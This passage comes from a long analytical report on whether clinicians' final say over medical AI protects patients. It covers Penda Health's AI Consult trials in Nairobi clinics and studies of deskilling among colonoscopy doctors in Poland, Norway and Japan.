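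Ranji's objection also applies to the claim that a doctor's review protects patients, which rests largely on measures of process. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 121 reported positive results. But most compared clinicians using AI with clinicians alone, which cannot show whether the clinician improved on the AI. Of the 26 studies about treatment, only four judged success by what happened to patients.

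### Models that have already been replaced

Every model in these trials is out of date. In one respect this helps the argument of the *JAMA* article, which sets aside an earlier meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Bentegeac and colleagues cite another large review in which language models beat human comparators in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Models have improved so quickly that neither review is much of a guide to the systems doctors can use now.

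The same applies to the paper's own evidence, as epocrates points out. GPT-4 and o3 have been replaced, as has o1-preview, the early OpenAI reasoning model tested in a 2026 *Science* study. A better model is more likely to beat a doctor when each works alone, but the effect on review is harder to predict. A newer system might make fewer errors but subtler ones, which would lower c. It might also explain its uncertainty more clearly, which would help the doctor decide when to intervene.

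Doctors also change. Most of the trials lasted about an hour, and *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, notes that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced AI system before. They may since have become better at working with AI, or lazier. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a tool. So c and f may be considerably higher or lower after a year of daily use.

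### Reviewing fewer cases

The *JAMA* essay mostly compares a doctor who checks everything with one who checks nothing, but hospitals can also choose which cases a doctor checks. The invented AI described earlier is right for 920 patients in 1,000. If it could mark the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest, and those contained 60 of its 80 errors, a doctor could review only them. If she fixed half the errors she reviewed but changed 10% of the right answers to wrong ones, she would correct 30 errors and introduce 14. Reviewing all 1,000 cases with the same skill, she would correct 40 and introduce 92.

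So whether the same doctor helps or harms depends on the arrangement. The helpful arrangement works only if the AI estimates its own uncertainty reasonably well, and 20 errors would still reach patients in cases no doctor had seen.

The computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar, who helped run the chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists, proposes something similar. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, he would let AI read the cases it is confident about and give the rest to clinicians, who would see the AI's opinion only when they were unsure. Doctors would then have no final say on the cases the AI read alone, which would break the World Medical Association's rule that a physician must review every output. The American College of Physicians might accept the arrangement for simple, low-risk decisions.

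Selective review also gives a doctor who wants to keep her authority a reason to use that authority sparingly. The radiologists in the Swedish trial often overrode the software, but they did so on examinations it had flagged as high risk, where false alarms were common and their judgment could help. A doctor who overrides an accurate system at random, or to show that she is still in charge, does more harm as the system improves.

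None of this affects Parsons and Rodman's argument from accountability. The two doctors, both co-authors of Goh's, can still want a clinician to answer for the decision even if review lowers accuracy. But they would then owe patients an estimate of how many extra errors they would accept to keep a clinician accountable.

### Whose work would go

Owens reports that when the essay appeared, John Whyte of the American Medical Association asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Today most people probably wouldn't. But many would change their minds if later trials showed that patients did better when an LLM treated them, and a profession that had based its security on their reluctance would be in trouble.

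Wachter compares doctors to a hotel doorman. A hotel that replaces him with an automatic door later discovers that he also did many other things for guests. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas American doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, according to an estimate they cite. Their reply is a good answer on diagnosis, but it doesn't show that patients could do without the doctor's other work.

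However, the other work may not need a doctor. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the essay's central claim plausible, suggests that long conversations about dying take up about 5% of an oncologist's week. He adds that a nurse or a palliative care doctor could often have them. On this view, patients would keep a human at the bedside, but many specialists would lose the work they had trained longest to do. Surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures would still need people, as the *JAMA* authors agree.

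Google's arrangement with AMIE threatens nurse practitioners, physician assistants and junior doctors before it threatens the supervising physician. In the simulated trial, AMIE did their work better than they did. The physician kept the final decision, and reviewing AMIE's cases took her about 40% less time than full consultations would have. A law requiring a physician to sign every plan would protect only the physician in that clinic.

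The physician would also no longer take the history, which for many family doctors is the most interesting part of the job and is how they learn to recognise an unusual case. The physicians who reviewed AMIE's notes rated this more highly than reviewing notes by the less experienced physicians, but they did it for a study. A doctor who spent every day approving messages to people she had never spoken to might feel differently, and a junior doctor who never took histories would have to find another way to learn to judge them.

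## Nairobi clinics: an AI that warns and a clinician who decides

In most of the diagnostic trials, a doctor either consulted an AI or checked its work. Penda Health, a company that runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, instead has an AI check its clinicians' work. The clinicians examine the patient and decide what to do, and software called AI Consult warns them if something in their notes looks wrong. Penda built the tool with its electronic records supplier, using OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. OpenAI also advised on the tool's development and paid for the first large study of it.

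Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, not doctors. They study for three years, spend a fourth as supervised interns, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. At Penda, whoever is treating the patient has the final say. Most consultations there would break the World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop rule, because no physician takes part.

### What happens during a visit

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. It runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes typing in the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines section of the patient's record and moves on. The record system sends GPT-4o everything she has entered so far, without the patient's name or other identifying details. Penda also gives the model standing instructions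 that cover local diseases, Kenyan guidelines and the clinics' own procedures. On average, the model takes under three seconds to return a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

| Response | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, though she can open the advice |
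| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red warning, the clinician can change her notes or her plan, and the software then checks them again. She can also keep her decision and carry on without asking anyone's permission.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, describes seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow box in the software prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri had to examine the child to learn what the high heart rate meant.

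A green response does not reliably mean that treatment was correct. When physicians later rated a sample of visits, they found treatment errors in 34% of those that ended with a green response on treatment, compared with 54% for yellow and 68% for red. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which the tool caught one problem and left another uncorrected. A clinician had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis, and the tool flagged that the patient's blood test also showed anaemia. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis but left bacterial tonsillitis in the record, although a test for streptococcus, its usual bacterial cause, was negative.

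### How clinicians changed the tool

Penda's first version, launched in February 2024, was a button that clinicians could press for a second opinion, choosing the kind of advice they needed. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians found the answers too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a one-paragraph summary. The summary accounted for 61% of requests over the next eight months, while use of the button rose from 4% to 47% of visits.

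Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told TIME that clinicians didn't always have time to read the advice, or felt they didn't need it. A tool that gives advice only on request won't help a clinician who is confident but wrong, because that clinician won't ask for it.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits from mid-2024. In 62% of them, clinicians left their notes and plans unchanged after consulting the AI. The reviewers judged that 7.8% of the AI's answers contained harmful advice, and 58% of that advice appeared at least partly in the final notes. But the AI's advice reduced the risk in only 22% of the visits where the clinician's first notes had raised a safety concern.

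Clinicians' apparent preference for the bad advice rests on a shaky comparison. Most of the harmful answers that reviewers rated as major concerns were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. The mistake could remain in the notes without anyone having followed the AI. The researchers found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

The second version runs in the background, so it no longer depends on clinicians asking for help, but this created other problems. Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and taking them back in front of the patient was awkward. Penda therefore moved the check to when the clinician leaves each part of the record. It added the green tick because clinicians were pausing in case a warning was coming.

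Staff also influenced what counted as dangerous. In early tests, clinicians got red warnings for not taking a fuller history than Penda's clinics normally record. They also got warnings about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Penda relaxed the first rule and fixed the second after clinicians reported it. When Penda's team sat in on consultations at every clinic, they found that warnings arrived too late to be useful because the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Engineers then rewrote the code.

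These changes made it easier for clinicians to use their authority well, though they added no formal authority, since clinicians could already ignore the advice. Warnings now came while a clinician could still change her mind, and she saw far fewer that weren't worth reading. This supports the American Medical Association's argument about workflow better than the failure rates of AI pilots do, although Penda never compared its tool with one built without clinicians.

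### From switching it on to coaching

On 30 January 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown. This let Penda compare the two groups' "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the software's last response on at least one part of the record was red.

For the first month, Penda trained the clinicians who had the tool but did little else to encourage them. At the start, the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had made almost no difference. Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings and found that most were sound. According to OpenAI, many clinicians didn't realise how important the red warnings were.

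In March, Penda began coaching. Each clinic had a peer champion, a respected colleague who showed others how to use the tool and gave weekly feedback. In training sessions, clinical leaders presented real cases in which a warning had improved a patient's care. Coaches also asked clinicians to type their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them afterwards, so a warning about a medicine could appear after the patient had collected it. Penda sent each clinician her left-in-red rate and told her which tenth of clinicians she ranked in.

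The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool also made 4% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues in the first month, a difference that could easily be chance, and 13% fewer from March.

Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but Korom and colleagues can't show how much. Penda was also fixing the delays and false alarms during the first month, clinicians were getting more practice, and no group had the improved software without the coaching. Coaching also didn't work on everyone. The clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved slipped back towards the end, and may have stopped paying attention.

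### The 2025 study: fewer errors, no clear gain for patients

The study covered 39,579 visits to 106 clinicians. (Its headline figure of 39,849 seems to come from swapping two digits in the size of the AI group.) A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. For the period after coaching began, the published results imply roughly these error rates:

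| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

By these figures, there was one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits with AI Consult. But physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool. Their definition was broad and could include leaving out advice to the patient or a follow-up plan, so this doesn't mean half the patients received the wrong medicine.

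The physicians judged the notes without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long among clinicians using it, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. The physicians also agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and helped analyse the results, and many of the researchers worked for Penda.

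Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. When Penda telephoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The gap could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

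Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including one about a death in each group. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician without access to the tool. The software, running unseen in the background, had recorded several red warnings about the patient's heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died during the study's first month, when red warnings did not always appear. The software had recommended oxygen, but Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician saw the warning. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

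### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the same tool more strictly in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Their trial ran at all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and used AI Consult 2.0, the background version with a newer release of GPT-4o. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the research. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

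The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and analysed results for 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool reduced treatment failures.

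Michigan Public reports the adjusted figure as a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which is confusing because the AI group had slightly more failures in the raw totals. The two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. At Zimmerman, the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the other group saw 401, while at Pipeline they saw 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where the AI group saw most of its patients, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment is reasonable, but the result is still uncertain and doesn't establish a benefit.

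The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. That was ambitious, because most people with a cough or a mild fever recover whatever the clinician writes, and Penda's care was already unusually good for Kenya. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A large benefit is now unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The comparison may also have understated the effect, because all of Penda's clinicians could use the button version in 2024, and some who worked without AI Consult had probably learned from it.

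The notes did improve. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the AI cost, but clinicians gave antibiotics to about as many feverish patients as before.

The same physicians examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases. Like the kidney specialists in the GPT-5 trial, Penda's clinicians mostly went wrong by giving good advice too little weight.

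Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives for using the tool because they wanted to study ordinary practice. More coaching might have led clinicians to follow more warnings, but it's less clear that patients would have recovered better. The earlier study found no clear benefit for patients, even after coaching reduced the number of unresolved warnings.

### Learning, trust and being watched

Obong'o and colleagues report interviews with Penda's staff about the button version, in which seven clinicians recalled initial scepticism or fear, including fear that the tool would replace them. Training, help from colleagues and improvements to the tool eased these worries. One clinician concluded that the tool "doesn't replace the need for clinical judgment and skills". *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (Bogdanffy, Mundzic and colleagues, 2026) reviewed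 13 studies, none of them conducted in Africa, and found several groups of clinicians who saw AI as an assistant.

Penda's clinicians had better reasons to feel secure in their jobs than a promise from their employer. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries, so clinical officers are hard to do without. AI Consult also gave them more to do, and a tool that checks clinicians' work doesn't let a clinic run with far fewer of them. In the 2025 study, a typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13 minutes without it, although in the trial the typical visit took 11 minutes in both groups.

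Later versions of the tool might do more than warn. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University, who wasn't involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that AI could draft the notes so that clinicians could see more patients, or could deal with patients itself. That could help people who now wait too long or get no care, but it would weaken the reassurance Penda's staff took from a tool that only warns.

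Many clinicians said they learned from AI Consult, and the 2025 study offers some evidence that they did. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which its first response to some part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while among the others it stayed between 45% and 50%. Those with the tool were avoiding mistakes before the software could flag them, or at least learning to write notes that wouldn't trigger a red response. Nobody tested how well they worked after losing the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on it could erode clinicians' skills.

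Trust in the tool grew, but staff had complaints. In an anonymous survey, all 36 respondents who had the tool said it improved the quality of their care, but 21 others who had it didn't reply and may have been less keen. More respondents were "somewhat satisfied" than "very satisfied". Staff objected to advice that didn't fit Kenyan guidelines or named drugs they couldn't get, and the button version once misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says the rest are seldom wrong.

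Penda's clinical leaders could see clinicians' notes, the software's responses and what the clinicians did next. Korom and colleagues describe the individual scores as encouragement and say that their rank surprised many clinicians. None of the clinicians quoted in the survey or the interviews mentions the monitoring. Njeri approvingly compares the software to a superior who tells her when she could do better, but she is talking about its advice, not about her managers.

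One complaint in the survey suggests how the scores could cause trouble. A clinician who prescribed injections kept getting red warnings "even after documenting that my patient vomits everything", which is a good reason not to use tablets. If she keeps to the injection, the visit counts against her score. Physicians found no treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended with a red response on treatment, so some clinicians get lower scores even when their treatment is correct.

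The clinician still has the final say, but counting unresolved warnings against her discourages her from using it, much as the fear of a lawsuit discourages an American doctor from overruling an AI. Penda could reduce the problem by having physicians review a sample of the unresolved warnings, as the trial did, and counting only those left unresolved without good reason.

### Patients had no documented part in the design

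Penda held round tables with its clinicians, surveyed them and watched them work, but its published accounts describe nothing similar for patients. Patients answered follow-up calls and satisfaction surveys. Those in the trial learned that clinicians might use AI, and any patient could decline to take part. Patients never saw the screen, so a patient wouldn't know if her clinician dismissed a red warning about her. Clinicians helped decide which warnings should appear as pop-ups, but nobody seems to have asked patients which warnings they would want to hear about.

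Some developers have involved the public more. Agweyu and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a "community-codesigned" chatbot for primary care. Patients had a much larger role in OpenAPS, an open-source system for people with type 1 diabetes, who must take insulin to control their blood sugar. Dana Lewis, an American with type 1 diabetes, worried that she would sleep through the alarm on her glucose monitor. She and Scott Leibrand built a louder one, added software that predicted her glucose levels, and eventually let the software adjust her insulin pump. In 2015 they published the design for others to use. In a randomised trial of 97 people, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, those using an open-source system of this kind spent about three more hours a day in the target glucose range than those using an ordinary pump and sensor.

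Both projects began with warnings that people could miss. Penda's clinicians wanted fewer, faster warnings, and they kept every decision. Lewis wanted to sleep safely, so she handed the overnight decisions to software that she could switch off. Her choice doesn't show what other patients would want, because she understood the system from helping to build it and was taking the risk herself. Penda can't expect a mother who brings in a feverish baby to design the software, but it could ask her whether she wants to know when the clinician and the AI disagree.

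## Polish colonoscopy: can the final decision-maker keep the skill to decide?

A clinician's final say protects patients only if she can still tell when the software is wrong. The best-known evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera into the large bowel and searches the lining for polyps while slowly withdrawing it. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over several years, and the doctor usually removes them during the procedure.

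AI for colonoscopy analyses the live video and marks anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor decides whether each mark shows a polyp or only a fold or a bubble, and whether to remove any polyp found. The software doesn't steer the camera, so it can't mark a polyp that the doctor never brings into view.

The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

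### What happened on the days without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that started using AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centres started using AI with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre in the later period, while doctors were getting used to the AI.

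The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients and between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

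The last column shows that even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, took the study to mean that AI "still spots more cancers overall". The figures don't support this, because the detection rate with AI was higher only in comparison with AI-free days in the same months.

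Across 20 earlier randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, some of that benefit may have come from poorer performance in the comparison groups.

The harm to patients may be smaller than the main result suggests. Advanced adenomas are the kind most likely to become cancer, and doctors found about 6 per 100 colonoscopies both before and after the AI arrived. But they were too rare for the study to rule out a decline.

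### Did the AI cause the fall?

The study had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. One large change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The four centres gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382.

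Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. This is possible, but the doctors' total workload probably rose by less than those figures suggest, because the extra patients filled places left by screening. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a Montreal study of 1,700 procedures, also counts slightly against tiredness. Detection without AI was as good later in a doctor's day as at the start, though the same may not be true over a busy winter. With AI, detection fell from 49.9% to 39.9% later in the day, perhaps because doctors grew weary of the alerts.

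A change in the mix of patients is a more serious possibility. Those examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they grouped age only as under 60 or 60 and over. They also didn't know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy.

The five women among the doctors account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. Their rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be chance. The women's larger fall may have nothing to do with their sex. Their starting rate was unusually high, and unusually high results tend to move back towards the average even if nobody's skill has changed.

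Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 27 years. Osmani suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps, and a doctor who has learned to wait for a mark may keep waiting when the AI is not in use. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a habit should be easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

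Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In a December 2025 reply to letters about the study, they more cautiously called their work hypothesis-generating, which is a fairer description.

### Norway and Japan found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reported a larger study from three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

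| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ran from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher, so a fall as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but this remaining gain disappeared after adjusting for differences between patients. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, which makes their results less certain.

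Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Another explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software. It didn't improve their detection, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some of them disliked using it. The Norwegian measure would also not show a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 mm, where AI helps most.

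A Japanese study fits the timing explanation poorly. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. As in Poland, the doctors worked both with and without it. Across 4,712 matched procedures, their detection rate without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high rates kept them. However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some loss of skill. The patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed, since doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of those examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers say these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them.

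The three studies together make a small or temporary effect more plausible than a general collapse of skill. None randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for months and then tested both groups unaided, which is the experiment that could settle the question.

### Why the final say depends on the skill

When an AI that marks polyps marks a bubble by mistake, the doctor sees the mark and can dismiss it. If the AI misses a polyp, nothing appears on the screen for her to overrule, so she can correct the mistake only by finding the polyp herself.

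Suppose 1,000 polyps come into view and the software marks 900 of them. A doctor who also searches on her own notices 70 of the other 100 and misses 30. If the share she notices falls by a fifth, roughly the relative fall in Poland, she notices 56 and misses 44. She still dismisses false marks every day, so a record of her overrides would look much the same as before. If the software marked 990 of the 1,000, the same decline would mean she missed only one or two more polyps.

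The loss of skill would matter most for growths that AI detects poorly. In a letter about the Polish study, the Israeli gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov single out serrated polyps, which can also become cancer and which AI does less to help doctors find. They worry that doctors will look for the software's marks instead of for polyps. The Polish detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, the most common serrated type that matters here, and Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the decline might be greater for those.

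The Polish study measured how well doctors did with the AI off, not how well they caught its mistakes. But both tasks require the doctor to search without a prompt. The single readers in the Swedish mammography trial needed a similar ability, and most had years of experience that future readers may lack.

### Losing a skill, never learning it and learning it wrongly

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits two American physicians, Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol, with introducing deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling as a set of terms for the different reasons doctors can lack a skill. Never-skilling means a clinician never develops an ability because AI does the work through which she would have learned it. Mis-skilling means she learns something wrong by accepting the AI's mistakes.

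Ron Keren, Bimal Desai and Daniel West argued in *JAMA* in May 2026 that never-skilling is the greater danger, because expertise comes from struggling with uncertain cases. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) uses chest pain as an example. In a study of more than 42 million American emergency visits for chest pain, only 5.1% of patients had acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. A trainee therefore must learn to consider many other causes. If AI always writes the first list of possible causes, she practises comparing lists instead of making her own.

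Experienced doctors can have the same gap. A cardiologist with 30 years' experience may see a rare tropical infection for the first time. If she accepts the AI's answer without working through the case, she has not learned to recognise the next one.

Mis-skilling can also happen at any age. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, doctors using AI remove roughly 11% to 39% more polyps that could never have become cancer. A trainee who sees the software mark these polyps every day might come to believe they all need removing.

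The little evidence from trainees is more encouraging than these warnings. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared only six Polish doctors, some trained with AI and some without, and found that those trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. A review of five randomised trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, found that AI helps trainees while they are using it. Its effect on their later performance without it remains unknown.

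### Can doctors safely let some skills go?

In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports a hopeful answer from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, who spoke at Newsweek's AI health summit. He once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. "Now, 15, 20 years later, they don't need to open the belly," he said, because surgeons can deal with many complications through small incisions.

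The comparison is right that a skill is valuable for what it does for patients. If a new method gives better results and includes a way to handle its own failures, keeping every surgeon expert in the old one may waste training time. Doctors have given up many techniques without regret.

The comparison with keyhole surgery works less well for a doctor who supervises AI. A keyhole surgeon changes how she operates, but she can still see the bleeding and judge whether she has stopped it. A doctor who stops searching for polyps loses the means of noticing that the software has missed one. Surgeons also still have to switch to open surgery in some operations, so "don't need to" is too strong. During the 15 or 20 years that Chehade describes, patients depended on older colleagues who knew how to do open surgery. Hospitals can't count on having such colleagues if experienced doctors lose the skill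 while trainees fail to learn it.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in their own letter on the Polish study, offer a more careful version of the argument. They call the change "skill reallocation": a doctor who no longer has to inspect every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole lining and deciding what to remove. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. This is a sensible test, but the Polish figures show no sign that the doctors' attention had gone somewhere more useful, since detection with AI was no better than before.

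Patients might still gain overall. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. If AI caused that difference, the benefit would outweigh a modest loss of unaided skill. But other things changed between the two periods, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI colonoscopy reduces cancer or deaths.

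If the software becomes good enough that doctors no longer need to search for polyps themselves, Chehade will have been right about this skill too, and the case for giving them the final say will have to rest on accountability.

### Ways to keep the skill

Regular work without AI is the most obvious remedy, and it may help, but it doesn't seem to be enough on its own. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule it, with patients or in simulation. The Polish doctors already did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the months when their unaided detection fell. The Japanese doctors also alternated, and their unaided detection didn't fall.

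Feedback might make the practice more useful. A hospital could run the software silently, as Penda Health did for its comparison group in Nairobi, and show the doctor afterwards which polyps she had missed. But the patient would already have left without having those polyps removed, so it would be better to start with recorded procedures.

A second remedy is for doctors to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Sánchez recommends forming hypotheses first and treating the AI's output as one more piece of evidence. The Swedish mammography software hid its marks until the radiologist had read the images. This is harder in colonoscopy, where the marks appear live and a second inspection would lengthen the procedure.

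Having doctors answer before they see the AI's answer can also make their current decisions worse, as it seemed to in some of the diagnostic trials. The practice is meant to make them better reviewers later, but those trials were too short to test whether it does. A teaching hospital might reasonably accept worse decisions from trainees on written cases, and let them see the AI's answer sooner when a patient is waiting.

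Simulation lets doctors practise handling mistakes that are rare in real work. Nan Liu, a researcher at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, proposes that students first show they can reason independently, then do exercises in finding and correcting AI errors, as Cottingham reports in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*. This addresses mis-skilling more directly than AI-free work does. But support for such measures is still mostly opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, specialists in lung procedures from ten countries broadly endorsed ways to prevent deskilling, but the survey did not measure anyone's skill.

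The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy wants doctors to be competent in standard procedures before they use AI (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*). Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI first to trainees and early-career doctors, because they gain most from it. These positions are compatible if trainees learn the basics first. Even the least experienced doctors in the Norwegian study had already done at least 100 colonoscopies.

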